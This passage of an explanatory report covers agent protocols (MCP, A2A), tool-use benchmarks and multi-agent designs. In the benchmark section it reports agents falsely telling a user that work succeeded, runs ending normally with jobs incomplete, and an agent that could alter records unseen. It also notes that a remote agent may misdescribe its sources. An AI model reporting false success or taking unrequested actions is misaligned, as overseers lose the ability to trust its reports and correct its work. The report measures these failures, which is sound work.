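The name `confirm_address` links the answer to the question. `requestState` contains what the server needs to resume, and the client must return it unchanged. Since the repeated call includes everything needed to process it, any server instance can complete it.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out these rules. Its field names differ from those in the May 2026 announcement of the release candidate. The announcement's example had a `resultType` of `inputRequired` and described the question with `type` and `schema`, where the final version uses `method`, `params` and `requestedSchema`. The spelling matters because clients must treat a `resultType` they don't recognise as invalid.

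A malicious client could alter `requestState`, for example to make it appear that the server had already approved a payment. If the field affects permissions or business decisions, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check and reject any altered copy. It should also tie the field to one user and one request, and make it expire soon. These measures don't stop a client from submitting the same valid state twice before it expires. If an action must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record of what it has done.

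In earlier versions, the server sent the client a request in the middle of the call, which required an open connection. The new method makes questions practical for servers that don't keep a connection open. In the release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says the method will let its tools ask the user before they create a paid project or delete data.

A server can now send such questions only while handling a client's request, so each one traces back to something the user or the agent started. But the reply doesn't prove that a person answered. The specification allows the client to gather the input "from the user or other sources", and a host that accepts every question automatically can send the same `inputResponses` as one that waits for the manager to answer.

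### Jobs that take minutes or days

A firm may require its finance director to approve any letter that threatens legal action, and the director may not reply until the next day. Holding a connection open that long is impractical because many clients and network devices cut off calls after a few seconds, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The optional Tasks extension to MCP lets the server return a receipt instead.

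1. The client lists `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks` among its capabilities when it makes the call.
2. The server decides whether the job will take long. If so, it returns a `resultType` of `task` with a `taskId`, a status of `working` and a suggested interval between checks.
3. The client sends `tasks/get` at about that interval to learn the status.
4. If the status changes to `input_required`, the client sends the answers through `tasks/update`. It does not repeat the original call.
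5. When the status becomes `completed`, the reply to `tasks/get` includes the result that the original call would have returned.

The client should save the `taskId`, so that it can continue checking after a crash.

A task's status is `completed` even if the tool returned an error, because `failed` refers only to protocol errors. An agent that checks only the status could therefore report that a letter was sent when the mail system had refused it. A client can also send `tasks/cancel`, but the server only has to acknowledge the message and may still finish the work.

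Tasks also weaken the advantage of a design without sessions, because a service with long-running tasks may still need to send some requests to a particular instance. When a client asks about a task, it must put the `taskId` in the `Mcp-Name` header so that a load balancer can route the request to the instance that holds the task's data. According to the Model Context Protocol project's specification for the extension, correct operation typically requires this routing.

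### Interfaces supplied by a server

The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a web page that the host displays inside the conversation. For example, a server could show overdue invoices as a table with a tick-box beside each customer, which is easier to check than a paragraph of text. The tool's definition gives the page's address, which begins with `ui://`, so the host can fetch and inspect the page before the tool runs.

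The host must display the page in a sandboxed frame, which separates it from the rest of the application. When the manager clicks a button, the page sends the host a JSON-RPC message, and the host can apply the same checks and approvals as it would to a tool call from the model. A review in advance covers the page's layout and code, but not the invoice details that arrive when the tool runs.

### What is going, and what comes next

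Version 2026-07-28 deprecates three older features. They still work, but developers should not build them into new software.

| Feature | What it does | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | The client tells the server which directories to work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's own settings |
| Sampling | The server requests text from a model through the host | A direct connection from the server to a model provider |
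| Logging | The server sends log messages to the client | The standard error output for local servers, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry |

The project promises at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so none of the deprecated features should disappear before late July 2027. Once Sampling is removed, the operator of a server that needs a model will have to pay for it through their own account with a provider, and the host will no longer decide which model processes the text.

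*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) announced the project's next priorities on 22 August 2026, including a way for servers to report events without waiting for a client to ask. A client can open a stream with `subscriptions/listen` to receive notices that a list of tools or a resource has changed, but it has to keep the stream open. The project plans to add webhooks, in which the server sends a message to a web address when something happens, and "channels" for the same purpose. The accounts server could then report a customer's payment on the day it arrived, before the agent sent another reminder.

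The Model Context Protocol project also sees a risk of confusion, because Tasks, `subscriptions/listen` and progress notices all deal with unfinished work but were developed separately. Without further effort, each could have its own rules for cancellation and errors. The project intends to make them work together and to move Tasks into the main specification once the extension matures. It also plans to use the HTTP format for local servers and to let a server with many tools reveal them gradually, since a long list takes more processing and tends to make the model worse at choosing among them.

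### What the host still has to do

MCP has no field for the manager's goal. A server receives individual calls, and the host and its model have to decide which call comes first, whether a result makes sense and when the job is done.

The host also has to enforce the user's wishes. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients "should" show the user the inputs before sending them, ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, set time limits and keep a log. The specification uses "must" only for requirements such as the form of messages and a server's duty to check its inputs. A host can therefore skip every confirmation and still exchange valid MCP messages. If one host asks the manager before each letter and another sends all three at once, the mail server can receive the same `tools/call` requests from both.

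## How well do agents use the tools they are given?

A `tools/call` message can follow the MCP specification exactly and still be a mistake. The accounts server runs whatever search the model requests, even if the model chose the wrong tool or gave the wrong date, and the model can then misread the reply. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often models make these mistakes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to many models and scored by the same rules.

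### How tool use goes wrong

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assign one main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failed runs by 20 models. The examples below apply their categories to the invoice job.

| Failure | Example | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model looks for unpaid invoices in old emails, although the accounts server has a search for them | 9.0% |
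| Wrong arguments | It searches for invoices issued more than 30 days ago instead of those more than 30 days overdue | 6.9% |
| Misread result | It reads the wrong row of the reply and writes to a customer who has paid | 7.6% |
| Premature stop | It writes to two customers and ends the job without looking for the third address | 18.7% |
| False report of success | It tells the manager that all three letters went out, although the mail server refused one | No separate category |

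Most of the other failures came from misunderstanding the task (15.1%), combining correct results wrongly (12.0%), never calling a tool (10.5%) and failing to recover from an error (10.3%). The shares are approximate because many runs fail in more than one way.

A false report of success is especially harmful because it gives the manager no reason to check. The closest evidence comes from *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which separated runs that visibly broke down from runs that ended normally but failed the final check. For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, more than 80% of failures ended normally. The model failed about 48% of its runs, so almost two runs out of five ended normally with the job incomplete or incorrect. Some of the closing messages in those runs may have admitted a problem, so this figure is not a count of false reports.

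Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, has published one failed run in full. The user wanted the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, plus the start date and locality of their own firm's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in notes about a construction company. The campaign data was in a Notion database that it could have searched. GPT-5 queried that database and found that three campaigns tied for first place. GLM 4.5 chose the wrong tool and stopped too early, but it honestly told the user that it couldn't find the campaign data.

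Newer models fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failed runs, compared with 3.8% for Opus 4.7. As a share of all tasks, early stops fell from about 8% to under 1%. But wrongly combined results rose from about 2% of tasks to 5%, and the overall pass rate improved by 2.3 points. An agent that stops early less often has more chances to make a mistake in the last step.

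### Benchmarks with real MCP servers

*MCP-Universe* (2025) covers six domains, including financial analysis and navigation, and its tasks require long series of calls to unfamiliar tools. In MCPMark, each task starts from a prepared state, such as a folder of files or a code repository, and a script checks the state the agent leaves. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, 2026) describes a similar benchmark, Toolathlon, whose tasks take around 20 turns on average.

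MCP-Atlas instead checks the agent's final answer. Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average, and a language model judges whether each one is present. The prompt doesn't name any tool. The agent sees 15 tools on average and needs about four of them, while the rest are plausible distractors.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Servers | What the check covers | Best early score |
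|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 11 | Whether the task was completed | 44.2% (GPT-5, high) |
| MCPMark | 127 | 5 | Final state of the files, database or website | 52.6% (GPT-5, medium) |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 | Task-specific scripts | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 36 | Facts in the final answer | 62.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The MCP-Universe score comes from *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which also gives 33.3% for Grok-4.

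Scores on MCP-Atlas have risen a good deal since its launch. In late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these three is uncertain. Part of the rise comes from changes Scale AI made to its method in April 2026, when it upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8% when Scale AI re-scored it under the new rules.

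An answer passes MCP-Atlas if it includes at least 75% of the listed facts, so an answer to a four-fact task can omit one and still pass. When Bandi and colleagues raised the threshold to 90%, the original Muse Spark's pass rate fell from 82.2% to 71.2%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 75.3% to 56.4%. The check also covers only the final answer, so an agent that gave the right figures but altered a record along the way would pass. MCPMark checks the final state, which makes it a better guide for jobs that change something.

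### Does the agent succeed every time?

Bandi and colleagues ran each model once per task, so their scores don't measure consistency. Wu and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-5 at medium effort succeeded on 52.6% of attempts. It solved 68.5% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 33.9% all four times. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 28.2% of attempts and solved 12.6% of tasks all four times.

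GPT-5's results imply that it solved about a third of the tasks in all four attempts, failed about a third in all four, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it had had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 8% every time and failed only about 5% every time. METR found almost the same split into thirds for GPT-5 on much longer tasks. A firm could therefore test an agent several times on the firm's own recurring jobs and hand over those it always completes, although four successes are weak evidence that it will keep completing a job that runs every week.

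These figures are for models from 2025. Current models probably do better, but a higher average score does not measure how many tasks they complete on every attempt.

### The cost of a long tool list

If each tool definition takes 300 tokens, 100 tools add 30,000 tokens to the prompt before the manager asks her first question. That is 15% of a 200,000-token context window. The harness sends the list again on every pass, so over the five passes of the invoice job the model processes 150,000 tokens of definitions, most of them for tools it never uses. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, this adds 30 cents to the job. Providers that can reuse their earlier processing of the list may charge less, but the definitions still take up space in the window.

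A long list of tools can also make the model less accurate. It leaves less room for the job's history, so the harness has to compact the conversation sooner and may lose an instruction. It also contains more tools with similar names and descriptions, which the model may confuse. Model Context Protocol's maintainers claim that longer lists lead to worse choices, but they cite no measurements.

In MCP-Atlas, which offered models at most 37 tools, choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of failure in about 3% of all runs. Bandi and colleagues did not vary the number of distractors while keeping the tasks the same, and leave that to future work. Toolathlon has 604 tools and lower scores, but its tasks are also longer and its checks are different. The benchmarks show that models sometimes choose the wrong tool from a short list, but how large this problem is with long lists remains uncertain.

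### The dispute over MCP and ordinary APIs

On 11 March 2026, Denis Yarats, chief technology officer of the AI search company Perplexity, announced at the Ask 2026 conference that the company was moving away from MCP internally. It would go back to command-line tools and ordinary APIs, the interfaces that services offer to any software. According to Intelligibberish's *Perplexity Ditches MCP* (2026), the company made the decision because tool definitions used too much of the context window and authentication caused friction.

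Accounts of the talk disagree about how much of the context window the tool definitions took up. *Perplexity Is Learning What I Learned Six Months Ago* (2026) attributes a figure of 40–50% to Yarats, while *Perplexity's CTO Declared They're Leaving MCP* (2026) gives 72%, or 143,000 of 200,000 tokens. Neither figure is safe to quote as his. The share depends on how many tools the host loads. At 300 tokens per definition, 143,000 tokens would correspond to nearly 480 tools.

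Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the same two complaints. *MCP Is Being Abandoned* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wrote a command-line replacement in 30 minutes. That is a fair argument against using MCP for a single connection, where a shared standard saves little work.

An ordinary API doesn't solve the context problem either if the model has to choose among its functions, because the model still needs descriptions of them. It can do without those descriptions when a developer writes the right call into the program in advance, or when it already knows a common command and reads the instructions only if necessary. The API also requires its own credentials, though a developer may find one key for one service easier to manage.

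Several participants in the dispute had products to sell. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers, replied that the debate had produced no new arguments and that MCP was far from dead. It noted that Perplexity was also switching to its own new Agent API product. The chip company Cerebras, in *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026), argued that MCP's overhead is worth accepting because the protocol provides specific paths that people can audit. Developers can also log calls to an ordinary API, but they have to build the logging for each connection.

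### Letting the agent write code

People often cite Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as a second critic of MCP from that spring. Its main argument is older. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* (2025), a post by Varda and Pai, appeared on 26 September 2025. Varda and Pai object to presenting MCP tools directly to the model. They propose converting the tools into functions in TypeScript, a programming language, and asking the model to write a program that calls them. For the invoice job, the central part might look like this:

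```ts
const invoices = await accounts.searchInvoices({ overdueMoreThanDays: 30 });

for (const invoice of invoices) {
  const customer = await records.getCustomer({ id: invoice.customerId });
  if (!customer.email) continue;
  await mail.sendEmail({ to: customer.email, text: writeReminder(invoice) });
}
```

The harness runs the program in a sandbox. The invoices and addresses pass from one function to the next without entering the model's context, so the model does not have to copy them or process the whole history after each call. Varda and Pai report that agents could handle more tools, and more complex tools, this way. They suggest that models may have seen a lot of real TypeScript in training but only a few contrived examples of tool calls.

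A disadvantage of the program above is that `continue` skips customers who have no address and reports nothing to the model. In the original job, the model received the failed lookup and searched old correspondence. A better program would report the missing address, but the model has to include that check when it writes the code, before any lookup has failed. Approval is also harder, because one request to run a program can send many letters. The host would need to pause each `sendEmail` call inside the sandbox to give the manager the same control as before.

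Cloudflare reported these gains itself, and it sells the kind of sandbox in which the code runs. Its documentation describes the software as experimental and advises caution in production. Nordic APIs' *How Code Mode Builds on MCP for Agent Tooling* explains that code mode is a layer on top of MCP that changes how the model invokes the tools.

### Loading tools when the agent needs them

Cloudflare later used the same technique to shorten the list itself. Its API has more than 2,500 endpoints, the separate operations that other software can call. At 300 tokens each, their definitions would take 750,000 tokens. In the video presentation *Code Mode*, Tomé and Curry say that an agent can reach all of them through two tools that take roughly 1,000 tokens. InfoQ (2026) identifies these tools as `search` and `execute`. The agent searches for the operations it needs, then writes code that runs them.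 The search results and the code take up more tokens on top of the initial 1,000.

MCP's maintainers plan to build a similar approach into the protocol through gradual loading, which they call progressive discovery. If the invoice agent started with two definitions and then loaded five more, it would use 7 × 300 = 2,100 tokens instead of 30,000. If the search misses the right tool, however, the model cannot choose it. Giving the model the full list avoids that risk, though it might still choose badly.

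### Which failures a better protocol can fix

Progressive discovery would address the problems caused by long tool lists. The maintainers have also promised a single rule for tool results, which should prevent some misreadings. Neither change would help the model judge whether it has finished the job.

Server authors are responsible for many of the wrong arguments that models pass to tools. Bandi and colleagues give the example of a model that queried a database for a column named `revenue` when the real name was `Revenue_USD`. The server's author could list the valid names in the tool's description, or return them in the error message so that the model can correct its query. Clear descriptions also help with what *MCP-Universe* calls the unknown-tools challenge, in which a model is unfamiliar with how to use a particular server's tools.

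An agent's success with tools depends more on the model than on the protocol. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5's success rate on GitHub tasks rose from 27% at low reasoning effort to 50% at high effort, with the same protocol and server. At medium effort, it succeeded on 76% of tasks with the PostgreSQL database but only 42% with Notion. The researchers attribute this gap to training data, which is easier to produce for software that runs locally, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

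Even if better protocols and servers eliminated every wrong tool choice, wrong argument and misread result, about three-quarters of the failures in MCP-Atlas would remain. The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggests that some of the repaired runs would also fail later for another reason. For the remaining failures, Bandi and colleagues recommend better stopping rules and a check of the final answer against the evidence from the tools. In the invoice job, the harness could do part of this by comparing the list of overdue invoices with the mail server's confirmations before it shows the manager the final message.

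## How does one agent hand work to another?

When a job needs skills or data that an agent lacks, it can pass part of the job to another agent through Agent2Agent (A2A). Suppose the accounts manager asks her firm's planning agent to arrange a day of visits to the three customers who still haven't paid. The planning agent can get their addresses from the customer records through MCP, but it has no traffic data, so it passes the route planning to an agent run by another company. In A2A's terms, the planning agent is the client and the route agent is the remote agent.

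### The four objects

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a JSON file in which an agent states its identity, skills, addresses and authentication requirements.
- A Message is one communication between the client and the remote agent. It consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.
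- A Task is a unit of work with its own ID and a state, such as "working" or "completed".
- An Artifact is something the task produced, such as a route or a map.

Under the A2A specification, agents should deliver results as artifacts and use messages for instructions, questions and progress reports. Clients must not rely on messages for anything critical, because the remote agent may not store them and a client that loses its connection can miss some.

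### One delegation from start to finish

The planning agent first needs the route company's domain name. Somebody can configure it in advance, or the agent can search a catalogue, but Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry. Once it has the domain name, the planning agent fetches the card from a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. This card is adapted from the specification's example:

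```json
{
  "name": "GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent",
  "description": "Plans routes and analyses traffic.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "url": "https://routes.example.com/a2a/rpc",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    },
    {
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "url": "https://routes.example.com/a2a/json",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
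    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "route-optimizer-traffic",
      "name": "Traffic-Aware Route Optimizer",
      "description": "Finds the best driving route in current traffic.",
      "tags": ["routing", "traffic"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The planning agent's model reads the skills to decide whether the remote agent suits the job. The client software must then choose the first interface it supports from the card's list, which is in the remote agent's order of preference. If the planning agent supports only HTTP+JSON, which uses ordinary web requests, it skips the first entry and takes the second.

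The choice of interface can affect the outcome, even though all of an agent's interfaces must behave in the same way. When a task needs authentication, Corti, which sells AI for healthcare, reports that state correctly through JSON-RPC. Through HTTP+JSON, it reports the task as failed, with an explanation in the status message. A client that checked only the state could give up on a task that only needed a login.

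The full card also lists the ways to log in, and the client obtains its credentials outside the protocol. The specification's example mistakenly puts the login requirement in a field named `security` instead of `securityRequirements`, the name given in the list of fields. Clients should ignore fields they don't recognise, so a developer who copies the example could publish a card whose login requirement some clients miss.

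The planning agent now sends its message:

```http
POST /a2a/json/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: routes.example.com
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Plan the fastest drive from 4 Dock Road to 12 Hill Street, 9 Mill Lane and 30 Station Road, in any order."
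      }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

`ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client, even when the client is itself an agent. If the client omits the `A2A-Version` header, the remote agent must assume version 0.3, the version before 1.0, and it returns an error if it supports only 1.0.

For a simple request, the remote agent can answer with a single message and create no task. Here it expects the work to take a while, so it returns a task:

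```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-310",
    "contextId": "ctx-45",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" }
  }
}
```

The `contextId` groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. The planning agent uses the task's `id` to ask about progress, with `GET /a2a/json/tasks/task-310`. When the route is ready, the reply contains the artifact:

```json
{
  "id": "task-310",
  "contextId": "ctx-45",
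  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "route-1",
      "name": "Customer visits",
      "parts": [
        {
          "data": {
            "stops": ["30 Station Road", "12 Hill Street", "9 Mill Lane"],
            "drivingMinutes": 95
          },
          "mediaType": "application/json"
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The planning agent can then put the visits in the manager's calendar.

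### What the client does in each state

| Group | State | Meaning | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | `SUBMITTED` | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Waits and follows the task |
| Active | `WORKING` | The remote agent is working on it | Waits and follows the task |
| Interrupted | `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The remote agent needs more information | Sends a message with the same task ID |
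| Interrupted | `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval | Arranges it, negotiates or refuses, and keeps following the task |
| Terminal | `COMPLETED` | The remote agent reports success | Collects the artifacts and checks them |
| Terminal | `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | Reads the status message, then starts a new task or looks elsewhere |
| Terminal | `CANCELED` | The task ended early after a cancellation | Checks for partial results or side effects |
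| Terminal | `REJECTED` | The remote agent declined the task | Changes the request or finds another agent |

Each name begins with `TASK_STATE_` in the actual messages. A ninth value, `UNSPECIFIED`, stands for an unknown state.

If the planning agent had left out the starting point, the route agent could have set the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and asked for it. The planning agent could then answer from its own context or ask the manager. When a task is set to `AUTH_REQUIRED`, the credential may reach the remote agent by other means, such as a login page. The remote agent can then resume work without telling the client, so a client that waits for a notice may miss the result. A client working for another agent can pass the authorisation request up the chain.

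A client can ask the remote agent to cancel a task, but the attempt may fail. Once a task reaches a terminal state, nobody can restart it. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that this rule gives every request a fixed record of its inputs and outputs. If the manager later wants to avoid toll roads, the planning agent starts a new task with the same `contextId` and can reference `task-310`. The original route remains available for comparison.

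### Waiting for a result

The planning agent set `returnImmediately` to `true` because the call otherwise blocks until the task finishes or the remote agent needs something. Ghumare considers this default reasonable for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, and suspects it is the cause when developers complain that their calls time out at a gateway.

The specification's section on `returnImmediately` makes blocking the default, but its description of the send operation requires the call to return immediately. Developers who follow different passages could build agents that behave differently, so a client should set `returnImmediately` explicitly.

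A timeout can also leave the client without a task ID while the remote agent keeps working. If the client resends the message, it may start the job twice, because remote agents can use the `messageId` to detect duplicates but don't have to. Version 1.0 added a `ListTasks` operation, which returns the tasks a client is allowed to see, so the client can look for the first task before trying again.

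After a call that returns at once, the client can follow the task in three ways.

**Polling.** The client asks for the task's status at intervals. This works with every A2A agent, even if the client is behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. Checking less often saves requests but can delay the result. For a 20-minute job, checking every 10 seconds takes 120 requests, while checking every two minutes takes 10 but can deliver the result up to two minutes late.

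With **streaming**, the client holds a connection open and receives each update in order as it happens. This suits a person watching progress on a screen. If the connection drops, the client can subscribe again and first receives the task's current state, but it may have missed messages in between. If the task has already ended, subscribing again returns an error, and the client must request the final state instead. The specification is inconsistent about whether a stream closes when a task is interrupted, so a client should be ready to reconnect after it answers a question.

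With push notifications, the client registers a webhook and the remote agent sends updates to it. This suits work that takes hours or days because neither side keeps a connection open, but the client needs an address that the remote agent can reach. The remote agent must try to deliver each update at least once. It may send duplicates, and it may give up after repeated failures. A well-designed client therefore ignores duplicates and polls occasionally in case an update never arrives.

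Streaming and push notifications are optional, and the Agent Card states whether an agent supports them.

### What the hiring agent cannot know

Under opaque execution, the route agent in this example could return a list of stops and a driving time without explaining how it found them. The A2A project gives security and protecting intellectual property as the reasons for this rule. The route company may have spent years on its software and may pay for data under a contract that forbids sharing. If it had to expose its tools and memory to every client, it might not offer the agent. Opacity also lets the company replace its model without asking its clients to change anything.

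The planning agent therefore cannot tell whether the route agent checked current traffic or guessed from typical journey times, whether it passed the job to a third company, or whether anyone kept the customers' addresses afterwards. The task's history may leave these details out, because the route agent decides which messages to store in it.

This matters less when the client can easily check the result. The planning agent can confirm that the route includes all three addresses and compare the driving time with another map service's estimate. If it had asked an agent to judge whether a customer was likely to go bankrupt, checking the answer might take as much work as producing it.

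Opaque execution lets an agent keep its workings private but doesn't require it to. One example extension in the specification attaches a list of sources to an artifact, which gives the client something to check. The list still comes from the remote agent, which may omit or misdescribe what it used, and people who supervise connected agents face the same limit.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

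Before the planning agent sends customers' addresses to an unfamiliar agent, it needs to know that the agent's card is genuine. A provider can sign its card by putting the content into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and then computing a signature over it with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed even one character of the agent's address.

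A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this card. It identifies the route company only if the client can verify that the key belongs to the company. The signature can include a web address for the public key, but a forger could copy the card, substitute their own server, sign the copy with their own key and link to that key. The copy would then have a valid signature. To detect the forgery, the client has to compare the key with one it already trusts, or confirm that the company controls the address the key came from.

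According to the specification, a signature lets a client verify that a card comes from the claimed provider. Ghumare, however, writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not settle identity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's description is safer for developers to rely on, because a signature can confirm the provider only after the client has linked the key to that provider.

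Neither version implies that the route agent can plan a good route. A card lists each skill's name, description, tags and, optionally, examples. The provider writes all of this and can sign it even if the description is exaggerated. The signature also doesn't cover later changes to the agent itself, such as a switch to a cheaper model. A firm that wants evidence of skill has to test the agent, for example on journeys for which the firm already knows the best route.

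Signing a card is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a card's signature before trusting it. A client that accepts unsigned cards relies on the security of the connection and on having the right domain name.

### Could MCP do the same job?

An MCP tool can run an agent, so a firm that already uses MCP may not need a second protocol. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, tested this by building the same system once with MCP and once with A2A. The system turned a plain-English description into a formal software model, such as a model of a library with its books and authors.

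In both versions, a collaboration agent sent the description to a solution agent, which wrote the model. One supervisor agent then checked the syntax with a parser, and another used a language model to compare the model with the original description. If either found a fault, the collaboration agent returned the feedback to the solution agent for another attempt, up to a set limit. In the MCP version, each agent was a server with a single tool. The researchers fixed the order of the steps in advance, and only the solution agent and the second supervisor used a language model. They validated both versions with 30 prompts, 20 of them complex.

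| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Types of coordination feature used | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in one delegation | 2 | 6 |

The A2A version needed about 51% more code than the MCP version. With MCP, one agent opened a connection to another and called its tool. With A2A, the first agent also had to discover the other agent, create a task, follow the task's state, pass on artifacts and handle completion.

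Some of that extra code let the A2A agents send status updates while they worked, whereas the MCP solution and supervisor agents returned only their final results. The difference in code therefore overstates how much more code A2A needs to provide the same service. Predoaia and colleagues call their work an experience report and give no success rates, running times or costs for either version. It is useful evidence about how much developers have to build, but it doesn't show which protocol produces better work or whether dividing the job among agents helped.

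Predoaia and colleagues also compared A2A and MCP against seven requirements. Both protocols met five: discovery, messages with several parts, asynchronous communication, interoperability and access control. Both only partly met the observability requirement, because neither has an ID that links all the sub-tasks of a larger job. The protocols differed only on conversations with several turns, which the researchers judged A2A to support and MCP not to. They based this judgment on the specifications, because none of their agents asked for clarification.

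That verdict is too harsh on MCP. The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol already had tasks that a client could poll and that could pause for input. The current version offers similar functions through its Tasks extension, and a server can also request input during an ordinary call. The study's treatment of A2A appears dated too, because its code marks completion with a `final` field that the 1.0 specification no longer contains.

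The remaining differences are narrower:

| Need | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what the other side can do | Tools with a defined set of inputs | Skills described in words |
| Long jobs | Optional Tasks extension | Part of the core protocol |
| Follow-up requests | The application links them, for example with a handle | A shared `contextId` |
| News after the connection closes | Webhooks planned | Optional push notifications |

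An MCP tool is probably enough for an agent inside the same firm that takes a request and returns one answer, and the study suggests this approach takes less code. A2A fits better when another company runs the agent, the work takes hours, and either side may need to ask questions or refine the result. The protocols also work together. The route agent could use MCP to query its own traffic database, and the planning agent would not see those queries.

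### Other designs

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) had much the same purpose as A2A but used ordinary web requests, whereas A2A started with JSON-RPC. The Agentic AI Foundation presents ACP's merger into A2A as a sign that the field is moving towards one standard.

Two other projects address problems that A2A leaves partly open. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source community project, is meant for agents that meet on the open internet without a shared platform. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, and the agent's owner can use a cryptographic key to prove control of it. ANP also lets two agents negotiate in natural language which protocol to use for the rest of their exchange. AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started and later donated to the Linux Foundation, builds infrastructure for agents, including a directory, identity services and secure messaging. It is designed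 to work alongside A2A and MCP, so a firm could find the route agent in AGNTCY's directory and delegate work to it through A2A.

### What A2A leaves to natural language

Researchers designed languages for software agents long before language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, from later that decade, labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking, telling, requesting or agreeing. The labels had formal definitions based on the agents' beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent that sent a "tell" message wanted the receiver to believe something. The main criticism of this approach, according to Predoaia and colleagues, is that nobody can check whether a message meets its definition when the agents' internal states are hidden. Later researchers therefore defined messages by their public effects, such as a commitment by one agent that everyone involved can see.

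A2A formally defines the state of a task but not the purpose of a message. Software can recognise that the route agent has rejected a job or needs more input without reading any text. But a message's `role` shows only which side sent it, and its text could be an order, a question, an offer or a promise. If the route agent writes "We can have this ready by noon", the protocol has no field for whether this is a commitment or an estimate. The planning agent's model has to infer that from the wording, and it may tell the manager that the route will be ready by noon when the other company never promised that.

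## Does a group of agents do better than one?

The planning agent hired a route agent because it had no traffic data. Developers also build groups from agents that could each attempt the whole job, hoping that several will do it better than one. The evidence supports this hope for jobs that split into separate parts, but much of the reported advantage comes from giving the group more computation than the single agent. Each group considered here serves a single principal, so none of its agents represents an opposing interest.

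### Four arrangements

Suppose the accounts manager wants to know which of her firm's 60 customers are likely to pay late next year. A group of agents could divide the work in several ways.

| Arrangement | How it would handle the job |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator with workers | One agent, the orchestrator, gives each worker some of the customers and combines their findings |
| Independent agents | Several agents each assess all 60 customers without contact, and software counts their votes or joins their answers |
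| Peers | Several agents assess the customers, read each other's answers and revise their own |
| Fixed pipeline | One agent collects payment records, the next estimates the risks and a third writes the report, in an order the developer has set |

Real systems often mix these. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans the research, saves the plan outside its context window and starts workers to search for different things. The orchestrator reads their findings and decides whether to start more workers. When it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations, as in a pipeline.

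Anthropic reports that it cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% by running three to five workers in parallel, each making several tool calls at once. Each worker has its own context window, so the group can read far more than one agent could hold and pass only summaries to the orchestrator. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found them, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

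A group can also include an agent that checks the others' work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15.6% improvement in task success from adding a check against the overall objective to ChatDev, a group of agents that write software. Existing checkers often did too little. For example, one approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess.

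### Voting and shared errors

Independent agents can improve on one agent through a simple vote. If three agents are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

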